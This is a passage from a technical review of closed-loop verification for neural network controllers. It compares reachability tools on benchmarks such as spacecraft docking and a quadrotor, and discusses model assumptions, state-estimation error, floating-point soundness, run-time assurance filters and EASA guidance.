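| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | Unknown |

The number of state variables alone predicts these results poorly. Two tools verified the quadrotor, which has twelve, while docking has only four and is still unsolved. The two problems with six variables took every tool less than eight seconds.

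### State variables

Splitting the initial set takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each side in half gives 2^n pieces for n variables, or 16 for four variables and 4,096 for twelve. Cutting each side into eight gives 4,096 pieces for four variables and 69 billion for twelve.

The quadrotor is less affected by this because only its three position coordinates and three velocities start with a range of values, while its angles and rotation rates all start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach divided each position range into eight parts and one velocity range into two, which gives 8 · 8 · 8 · 2 = 1,024 pieces. It analysed them in parallel and finished one every 3.4 s on average. At that rate, dividing all six ranges into eight parts would have produced 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days.

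Splitting the position coordinates presumably helps because it narrows the network's inputs and the range of altitudes, which must shrink from 0.8 wide at the start to 0.12 wide in the goal region. It does little to improve the analysis of the plant, because the quadrotor's acceleration does not depend on its position.

CORA needed only 33 s, and Sasaki and colleagues mention no splitting for it on this problem. Its polynomial zonotopes can represent a curved response over a wide set, so it has less need to split the set into small pieces. JuliaReach, which failed, truncated its Taylor expansions after the linear terms in the state, as it did on every problem where its developers list this setting. Quadratic terms might help, but they require much more computation as the number of variables grows. Including them raises the number of coefficients in each polynomial from 5 to 15 with four variables,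 and from 13 to 91 with twelve.

### Seventy-two variables on a graphics processor

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) reports the largest number of state variables among recent results. Its tool, DiffReach, combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN bounds for networks, much as CROWN-Reach does, but computes both on a graphics processor.

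Graphics processors are fastest with arrays of a fixed size, so DiffReach restricts its polynomials to linear terms and products of a variable with time. For 72 state variables, this takes about 10,500 coefficients, while a full set of quadratic terms would add about 194,000. DiffReach puts everything it leaves out into the error interval, so it gives up some precision for speed.

Shen and Chou tested the tool on a swarm of six quadrotors. A spring-like force pulls each quadrotor towards the swarm's centre. Enclosing two seconds of flight took 0.20 s, compared with 0.14 s for a single quadrotor with 12 variables. In the position coordinates, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs. The simulations probably miss some extreme states, so the true ratio should be slightly smaller.

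The result for the 72-variable swarm is impressive, but the test differs from a competition problem. Shen and Chou measured the size of the enclosures and did not prove a specification. They also don't mention a neural controller, so the test may only show that the analysis of the plant scales.

A robot arm with ten joints gave looser results, although it has only 40 state variables:

| | Horizontal range of the arm's tip | Vertical range | Time |
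|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated runs | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, one piece | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

The arm is probably harder because the position of its tip depends on all ten joints together, while the quadrotors influence each other only through a fairly simple force. Splitting the set into 512 pieces took only seven times as long as analysing it whole, because the graphics processor handles many pieces at once, but it removed less than a third of the horizontal surplus. The speeds of all ten joints are uncertain at the start, so halving each range would already take 1,024 pieces. Faster hardware reduces the time each piece takes but does not change how quickly the number of pieces grows.

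### Width of the initial set

The TORA problem, a cart on a spring, shows how a wide initial set increases the computing time. JuliaReach took 66 s for the controller that has to keep the state within a range, but less than 0.2 s for each of the two that have to reach a goal. Dividing these times by the number of boxes and control steps explains the difference:

| | Stay within the range | Reach the goal |
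|---|---|---|
| Sides of the initial set | 0.1 each | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Boxes | 240 | 1 |
| Sides of one box | 0.02 to 0.033 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Control steps | 20 | 10 |
| Time per box and step | 0.014 s | 0.012 s and 0.015 s |

JuliaReach's developers cut the first controller's wide initial set into boxes about as large as the initial set of the other two controllers. Each box took about as long per step as in the easier cases, even though the first controller has five times as many neurons. The total time was about 500 times as long, almost entirely because there were 240 times as many boxes and twice as many steps.

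If a method only works on boxes up to a certain width, doubling every side of the initial set multiplies the number of boxes by 2^n, where n is the number of variables. Widening the set therefore adds more work when there are more variables. A twelve-variable problem can still be easy if its initial set is tiny, and a four-variable problem can be infeasible if the method needs very small boxes.

Attitude control is easy partly because each of its six variables starts within a range only 0.01 wide. The competition report gives no results for a wider set, so the verdict is little evidence of how the tools would cope if the starting attitude were less certain.

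### Control steps

The TORA times suggest that computing time for a piece of fixed size grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. CORA took about 0.45 s per control step on CartPole and 0.67 s on the quadrotor, so CartPole's 500 steps do not take too long to compute, but errors can build up over that many steps.

Suppose the enclosure grows by 1% per step, after accounting for the controller's stabilising effect. It would be 1.5 times its initial width after docking's 40 steps, which may be acceptable, but 145 times its initial width after CartPole's 500 steps. A method can therefore work well on most of the competition's problems and still fail on CartPole.

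CartPole also leaves little room for such growth. The pole's angle starts within ±0.1 and has to be within ±0.001 from the eighth second onwards, so the enclosure has to shrink a hundredfold. Without a controller, a small tilt would double about every 0.13 s according to the published equations, or nearly 80 times in 10 s. The controller prevents this, but a tool can prove that it does only if the enclosure captures the controller's corrections accurately.

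Sasaki and colleagues plausibly suspect that the frequent control steps are the cause. An error in the computed command has less effect if the command lasts 0.02 s instead of 0.1 s, which roughly offsets the larger number of steps. Errors from converting or simplifying the sets at each sample do not shrink in this way, so they are a more likely explanation than command errors. Running the same controller with a longer control period would test this, as long as it still balances the pole.

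Shen and Chou measured how surplus grows with the horizon for a single quadrotor with a neural controller, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They compared the volume of the enclosures with the volume covered by simulated runs:

| Horizon | One piece | Eight pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 times the simulated volume | 1.9 times |
| Five times as long | 18.6 times | 6.2 times |

These are medians, and they leave out every case in which the enclosure became infinitely large. This happened in 42% of cases without splitting, and in 24% with eight pieces, which divide the ranges of the three angles. The table therefore makes the long horizon look better than it is. But volume exaggerates the surplus when there are many variables. If the volume covers all twelve variables, a factor of 18.6 means each side is only about 28% too long on average.

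DiffReach can handle 72 variables over a short horizon, but a long horizon with a neural controller is still difficult for it, even with only twelve variables. Shen and Chou list long horizons as an open problem, along with systems that involve contact or sudden switches.

### Nonlinear plants

The single and double pendulum problems are useful to compare because their controllers have the same size and come from the same training method. Both run for 20 control steps of 0.05 s, and JuliaReach used the same precision settings for both. It took 0.34 s per piece for the single pendulum and 11.5 s for the double pendulum, about 33 times as long.

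The single pendulum's equation contains one sine, while the double pendulum's equations contain sines and cosines of the difference between the two angles, squared speeds, and division by an expression that also depends on the angles. Each arm's acceleration depends on both angles, both speeds and both torques. The double pendulum also has twice as many variables and a wider initial set, so the factor of 33 doesn't measure the effect of nonlinearity alone.

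On this problem, CROWN-Reach used three times as many pieces as JuliaReach but averaged 0.3 s on each, so it finished in about a minute, compared with 14 minutes for JuliaReach. Part of the advantage may come from running pieces in parallel. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 s, and Sasaki and colleagues do not mention whether it tried splitting. On the quadrotor, CORA was far ahead of CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach failed, so no tool is best for every kind of difficulty.

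A nonlinear term causes more difficulty when the set of states is wider. If a plant's equation contains the product of two variables, each within ±r of some central value, replacing the product with a linear formula causes an error of up to r². In attitude control, r is 0.005 at the start, so the error is at most 0.000025. In the double pendulum, r is 0.15, so the error can be 900 times as large. Attitude control is therefore easy to verify despite its complicated equations.

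The same calculation helps explain why the quadrotor is less difficult than it looks. Its equations contain many products, but none multiplies two of the six variables that start with a range of values. Each velocity is multiplied only by functions of the angles or by rotation rates, and the angles and rates start at exactly zero, so the products add no error at first. Later errors depend on how much the angles vary as the controller tilts the quadrotor. In the double pendulum, all four variables are uncertain from the start and interact.

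In their 2023 paper on POLAR-Express, Wang and colleagues warn that range methods can accumulate large errors if the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is wide. But a problem with a linear plant can still be hard, as docking shows, because the network is nonlinear.

### Network size

The competition's controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs, twelve, and the VerticalCAS networks have the most outputs, nine each. The docking controller has about 67,000 weights, while VNN-COMP's problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million.

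Within the competition, network size explains little of the difference in difficulty. CORA verified the unicycle's 500-neuron controller in 8 s but could not verify the double pendulum's 50-neuron controller. It also took 180 times as long on one of the two navigation controllers as on the other, although they are the same size. CROWN-Reach took an hour on the quadrotor, whose controller has 192 neurons. Its bounds on the network can scale to very large networks, according to its developers, so the wide initial set and the plant are probably what made it slow.

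A tool that can handle a huge network in isolation may fail on a small one in a loop, partly because the loop uses the network many times and surplus from one step feeds into the next. Over 40 steps, the docking controller acts like a network with 80 hidden layers, with the plant's motion after every two layers.

Closed-loop verification also requires tighter bounds. To prove that an image classifier gives the right label, a tool only has to show that the label's score stays above the others, so loose bounds are enough when the lead is large. A controller's command has no such threshold, and any looseness in its bounds widens the next set of states, even if the system is in no danger of violating the specification at that moment.

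Splitting is also less effective in a closed loop than on an isolated network. A tool for isolated networks can discard a piece once it has proved the property for it, but in a loop the tool has to follow each piece to the end of the horizon, and the piece may become too wide again on the way. If a tool divided every piece into ten at each step, it would have 10^40 pieces after 40 steps. It could merge them, but that would bring back some of the surplus that splitting had removed.

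Finally, a nonlinear plant introduces functions that tools for verifying a network on its own do not cover. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the usual bounding methods handle a fixed list of basic operations, such as activation functions, and cannot directly bound a function in which several variables interact. Their tool, CLIPPER, can do this, but they still describe scalability as the central obstacle in closed-loop verification.

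### Networks with thousands of layers

The 2026 work on linear plants by Wang and colleagues reaches much larger networks by proving a different kind of property. They bound the incremental gain, which measures how strongly a disturbance can change the system's behaviour. Take two runs from the same starting state, with disturbances d and d', and let e and e' be the outputs of interest. A gain of at most g means that, for any number of steps K,

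Σ|e_k − e'_k|² ≤ g² · Σ|d_k − d'_k|², summed over steps 0 to K

The most precise method describes every neuron separately, so its memory use grows quickly with the size of the network. The small-gain method, which needs the least computation, replaces the network with a single number, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Wang and colleagues combine elements of both. Their method keeps some information about how the network and the plant interact, but its final condition does not grow with the number of layers.

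They tested all three on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, using networks with 50 neurons per layer. The table shows the best bounds for a plant with one state variable:

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron separately | 6.48 | 6.41 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Wang and colleagues | 6.51 | 6.46 | 6.49 | 6.92 |
| Small-gain | 7.40 | 7.14 | 7.35 | 7.61 |

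The precise method ran out of memory at 80 layers, or 4,000 neurons. The new method handled 250,000 neurons, and it lost very little precision on the networks small enough for both methods. The results for a plant with five state variables are similar.

The method is less general because the plant has to be linear, apart from uncertain parts that satisfy certain bounds. It therefore does not apply directly to a double pendulum or a quadrotor. Its test systems are also synthetic and have at most five state variables, with almost all of their size in the network.

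Wang and colleagues also built a docking example with the competition's equations of motion but a different controller. A conventional linear controller stabilises the deputy, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The actual thrust may differ from the command by up to 5%. Their method gives an upper bound of 1.23 on the gain from a thrust disturbance to the deputy's position and velocity. Describing every neuron separately gives a bound of 1.15, and the small-gain method gives 1.79.

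Even the precise method did not run out of memory on this example, so a network of this size can be analysed in full detail, at least for this property. Unlike a result for a fixed horizon, the bound holds for any number of steps, but it does not show that the deputy obeys the speed limit. If one of two otherwise identical runs gets an extra push of 1 N for one second, a gain of 1.23 only guarantees that their states never differ by more than 1.23, in a measure that combines metres and metres per second, while the smallest starting margin in the competition's docking problem is 0.007 m/s.

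## What would a proof about the docking model say about a real spacecraft?

A proof for the competition's docking problem would show that the deputy never exceeds the speed limit in the first 40 seconds, from any state in the initial set. It would assume that the deputy moves exactly as the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations predict and that the supplied network sets the thrust once per second. It would not cover the rest of the flight, which takes at least five more minutes, or a retrained version of the network. A real spacecraft differs from the model, and even small differences could matter because the smallest starting margin is only 0.007 m/s.

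### Orbit, thrusters and rotation

The table compares several assumptions with that margin. The calculations use the problem's published values, and the sizes of the faults are only examples.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Possible change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| The spacecraft are close together compared with their distance from the Earth | 150 m apart, 7,230 km from the Earth's centre | Less than 0.000001 m/s in 40 s |
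| The chief's orbit is circular | Eccentricity of 0.01 | About 0.001 m/s in 40 s |
| No disturbance | A steady push of 0.002 N that the controller does not correct | 0.007 m/s in 40 s |
| Exact thrust | 5% too much thrust at full power on both axes | 0.006 m/s per control step |
| Any thrust between −1 and 1 N is possible | The shortest pulse lasts 0.1 s at full power on both axes | 0.012 m/s per pulse |
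| No delay | Full thrust on both axes ends 0.1 s late | 0.012 m/s |
| Exact knowledge of the velocity | An error of 0.01 m/s on each axis | 0.014 m/s at the start |

The first two assumptions make the equations of motion linear, as de la Barcena, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates*. These assumptions have little effect over 40 seconds. Thrusters and sensors are a greater concern. Many small thrusters can only be fully on or off, so they fire in short pulses to produce a small average force. A single pulse could use up the whole margin.

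The model assumes constant mass, which matters little over 40 seconds. At an exhaust speed of 600 m/s, full thrust on both axes for that long would use about 0.13 kg of propellant, or 1% of the deputy's mass. A wrong estimate of the initial mass could have a larger effect.

The model also omits motion out of the orbital plane. In the linear equations, this motion doesn't affect motion within the plane, but a real speed limit would apply to all three velocity components. At the starting state closest to the speed limit, an out-of-plane speed of 0.08 m/s is enough to exceed it. The network neither receives this speed as an input nor controls it.

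Finally, the model treats the deputy as a point that can push in any direction at any time. A real spacecraft has thrusters fixed to its body, so the direction of thrust depends on its orientation. If its orientation is off by 5 degrees, a thrust of 1 N along one axis also produces an unintended 0.09 N along the other. At the tightest starting state, a total forward push slightly smaller than that breaks the speed limit within a second. The spacecraft could also obey the speed limit and still arrive with its docking port facing the wrong way.

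A benchmark can include some of these effects. For example, the competition's unicycle problem adds an unknown error of up to 0.0001 to the car's acceleration, and a proof has to hold for every possible value of that error. The organisers could add similar errors to the docking thrust, but if realistic errors made the property false, they would probably have to lower the starting speeds too.

### Errors in the estimated state

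A real controller receives only an estimate of the state, so the true state may lie outside the initial set even when the estimate lies inside it. If each velocity component can be wrong by 0.01 m/s, a deputy with an estimated velocity of 0.28 m/s on each axis may be flying at 0.29 m/s on each axis, which is above the limit at the nearest corner. Operators would have to start the manoeuvre only when the estimate is well inside the set.

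Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify closed loops in which the controller sees x + e instead of x. The error e stays within known bounds but can change at any moment in the most harmful way. Their method works backwards in time and gives each state a value V. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the region of failure, with negative values inside it. At the end of the horizon, V equals l. For a short time step Δt, the rule for earlier times is roughly

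V(x, t) = min( l(x), min over e of V(x⁺, t + Δt) )

where x⁺ is the state that follows x when the controller acts on x + e. The value of a starting state is therefore the closest that any permitted sequence of errors can bring the system to failure. If it is positive, the system is safe.

Their first example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The formula makes the worst errors easy to find, because they are always at the ends of their ranges.

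Lin and colleagues obtained the error bounds by running the network on test images from a flight simulator. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the observed errors. If the bounds are widened to cover 99.7%, the worst errors they allow can push the aircraft off the runway.

The guarantee therefore excludes about one observed error in 300. A run that used 20 images with independent errors would have a 6% chance of at least one error outside the bounds. The proof would no longer apply to that run, though the error would not necessarily cause an accident. The bounds also come from simulated images, and a dirty lens or wet runway could cause larger errors.

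Lin and colleagues also tested a neural network that steers a rover around obstacles in the dark. The error in the rover's position estimate grows by 0.1 m per second on each axis until the rover switches on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. For each state, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands the network could give for the possible estimates, and the method assumes the worst command in that range. Computing the bounds for a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and the backward calculation took another 20 seconds.

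The results show how long the rover can safely drive in the dark before it needs the headlights. They also show again that random testing can be weak. For the conventional controller that the network learned to imitate, 10,000 simulated runs from every grid state missed many of the unsafe states that the backward calculation found.

In a separate test with one obstacle, NNV, a former entrant in the competition, computed an unsafe region with 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the one Lin and colleagues found. However, Lin and colleagues ran NNV themselves and configured it to replace the set with a box at every step, which causes wrapping.

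The docking problem has four state variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would be as large as the rover's. But if the grid covered velocities from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s, its points would be 0.01 m/s apart, which is more than the smallest starting margin. Reducing the spacing to 0.001 m/s for both velocities would take 100 times as many points. A grid calculation is also approximate, so a strict proof would need a bound on its error.

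### Cameras

Bounds on the estimation error leave out how the camera produces those errors. The camera is hard to include in the loop because no simple formula gives the image for a given state. Researchers therefore often replace the camera with a surrogate, a neural network that generates an image from the state. Together, the surrogate, the perception network and the controller map the state to a command, so a closed-loop tool can analyse them as one large network.

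*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft in 2022. They trained an image generator on simulator images and gave it two extra inputs to represent everything that can vary while the aircraft stays in the same place. The proof has to hold for all values of those inputs, but it only covers images the generator can produce, so it would miss a shadow on the runway that the two inputs cannot represent.

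Later work tries to improve the surrogate. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a deterministic model, while *Stochastic World Models* (2026) keeps the random variation. The 2026 paper tests its model on images not used in training by checking whether the perception network gives similar estimates for the generated and original images. This is a sensible test, but it provides statistical evidence and does not prove that the surrogate covers every image.

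The paper also applies its verification method to emergency braking, a problem it describes as still open. One network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a front-facing camera, and another sets the brakes 20 times per second.

A docking camera would face its own difficulties, such as glare from the Sun, hard shadows and the Earth in the background. It would also have to determine the chief's orientation. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) addresses this kind of task with an image-based estimator of position and orientation that is designed to be correct from the outset.

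### The arithmetic on board

Most proofs about neural networks treat their weights and outputs as real numbers, but rounding on the onboard computer can change more than the last digits of a sum. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a simple example in ordinary double precision, with results rounded down:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first sum, the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, so the 1 disappears. A verifier that uses the second order can correctly prove that the real-number result is exactly 1, while an onboard computer that uses the first order gets 0. Parallel processors can change the order from one run to the next. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the onboard computer still rounds.

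Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit this by using a sum like the one above as a hidden switch. The switch is always 1 in the real-number network but 0 on a particular computer, where it activates different behaviour. They built such networks, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs correctly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) raises the same general problem and, according to Szász and colleagues, calls it the implementation gap.

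An honestly trained docking network is much less likely to have such a problem. Single-precision rounding changes a number by less than one part in ten million. Unless the network has extremely large weights, rounding should change the thrust by far less than the 0.057 N per axis that matters at the tightest starting state.

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and energy, is more of a concern for a small onboard computer. With 8-bit weights, each weight can be off by about 0.4% of the largest weight in its layer, and each sum in the docking network's second hidden layer includes 256 of these errors. The quantised network is effectively a different controller, so it needs its own proof.

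Engineers can also choose arithmetic that is easier to analyse. Fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, allow a guaranteed bound on the rounding error, and a closed-loop tool could add this bound to every command. Alternatively, general-purpose software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC can analyse a network as a program. The logic circuits of Kresse and colleagues avoid most of the rounding problem because they work almost entirely with bits.

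### A filter between the network and the thrusters

Run-time assurance protects a spacecraft without a proof about its network. A filter checks commands before they reach the thrusters and changes any that could lead to a violation. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) describe such a filter in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Their deputy has the same mass, maximum thrust and speed limit as in the docking problem, but it moves in three dimensions and has to inspect the chief instead of docking with it.

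For the speed limit, the filter calculates the remaining margin

h = 0.2 + 2n·|s| − |v|

and requires that its rate of change h' satisfy h' ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. When it reaches zero, it may not shrink any further. Among all the thrusts that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the network's command. Dunlap and colleagues enforce six such conditions at once, including one that prevents a collision.

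At the tightest starting state of the docking problem, h is 0.0074 m/s. If, for example, α(h) is h per second, the docking equations show that the condition allows a forward thrust of at most 0.057 N on each axis. A network command of 0.3 N on each axis would therefore be reduced to 0.057 N, while a braking command would be unchanged.

The proof now concerns only the filter and the plant, so the size and training of the neural network controller don't matter. The proof must show that, in every safe state, some available thrust satisfies all the conditions. An engineer could fly the competition's unverified network behind such a filter.

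The filter still relies on the model and the estimated state, so most of the assumptions in the table apply to it too. It can also interfere with the task. In one experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, frequent speed corrections kept the deputy closer to the chief, and the deputy no longer inspected every point. A proof about the network would still be useful because it could show that the filter never has to intervene in normal operation.

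### Drones in place of spacecraft

Testing in orbit is expensive and risky, so researchers use drones to imitate spacecraft in a laboratory. De la Barcena and colleagues planned to use the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadcopter, to imitate a docking spacecraft. They calculated the spacecraft's path under two neural docking controllers and scaled it down for the drone to follow.

However, their results come entirely from simulation. They named real flights as the next step and expected problems from imperfect models of air flow, delays and motors at their limits. The drone also only traced a path that the network had produced for an ideal spacecraft, so errors in the drone's flight never reached the network. The test could show that a drone can reproduce a docking manoeuvre, but not how the controller reacts to errors.

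Dunlap and colleagues flew quadrotors in a caged flight area, using controllers trained for inspection. Each controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons, as in the docking problem. In six experiments, the controller and the filter received the simulated state, and the quadrotor followed the resulting path with small deviations. In three repeats, the controller and the filter instead received the quadrotor's state as measured by cameras and converted to the scale of the spacecraft.

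When the test was repeated without the spacecraft filter, the network kept changing the thrust in response to noise in the measured state. After one orbit around the chief, the vehicle drifted towards a wall of the flight area, and a separate safety system had to prevent a crash.

To test whether the filter could keep the deputy at least 10 m from the chief, Dunlap and colleagues used a conventional controller designed to steer towards the chief. When the filter received the simulated state, the simulated deputy stayed outside the 10 m limit, but the quadrotor crossed it slightly because the filter had no information about the quadrotor's deviations. When the filter received the measured state, both crossed the limit but then stayed close to it. The filter prevented a collision but did not enforce the limit exactly, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do in the ideal model. Dunlap and colleagues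 suggest using filters that allow for disturbances.

These tests may be harsher than a real flight because they magnify measurement errors. The repeated experiments multiplied the quadrotor's distances by 65 and its times by 10 to represent the spacecraft, so an error of 1 cm/s in the quadrotor's measured speed became 6.5 cm/s, almost nine times the smallest docking margin. The tests are easier in other respects, because a computer still calculates the orbital motion and the effect of the thrusters. The quadrotor flights provide evidence about noisy measurements but not about faulty valves, propellant or rotation.

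Hardware tests of a robot arm designed to grasp space debris also showed a similar gap. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes how the arm's developers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target at the right point, and checked them by formal proof and with monitors during operation. The monitors detected faults the developers had deliberately introduced. The physical tests also revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements the system had appeared to meet in simulation.

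### What ESA and EASA ask for

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024), from the European Space Agency's Advanced Concepts Team, describes a research method for proving properties of neural controllers in space; it is not a certification rule. The method replaces random simulations with Taylor polynomials that describe whole regions of trajectories, and it splits a region when one polynomial is not accurate enough. It can then calculate a polynomial for a particular event, such as the closest approach to another spacecraft, and rigorously bound its values and error. One of the paper's examples concerns the relative motion of two spacecraft, as in docking.

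Aviation regulators are further along with general guidance. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to specific areas of aviation. These rules show what a regulator might want besides a proof, although they would not apply to spacecraft.

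In *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. This evidence includes clear requirements, control over the training data, robustness tests, in-service monitoring and a link to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. A closed-loop proof could provide part of the verification. Its initial set and error bounds could help define the operational domain, but someone would still have to show that the real system stays within them.

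EASA also asks for configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. This is essential for a proof about a network, because the proof no longer applies once retraining changes the weights.

The proposal does not yet cover controllers like the docking network. It addresses supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace. The proposal also concentrates on AI that assists people or works in a team with them, whereas the docking network controls the spacecraft alone.

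### The value of a small model

Even so, the docking benchmark uses a network of realistic size. Dunlap and colleagues, who flew networks of the same size on real hardware, call this architecture the common default for their training method. The VerticalCAS networks, which generate advisories for pilots, are smaller, with 100 hidden neurons each. A tool that can handle only small networks could therefore already be useful for some safety-critical controllers.

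A failure in a simple model can also reveal more about the real system than a success. If the docking network exceeded the limit by 0.05 m/s with perfect sensors and thrusters, the errors in the orbital equations would be too small to explain it, and an engineer would have good reason to reject the controller. If it exceeded the limit by only 0.0005 m/s, a slightly elliptical orbit might remove the violation. This reasoning also requires that the simplification make the task easier or leave it nearly unchanged. The discrete-time TORA problem does not meet this condition, because no controller can reach its goal.
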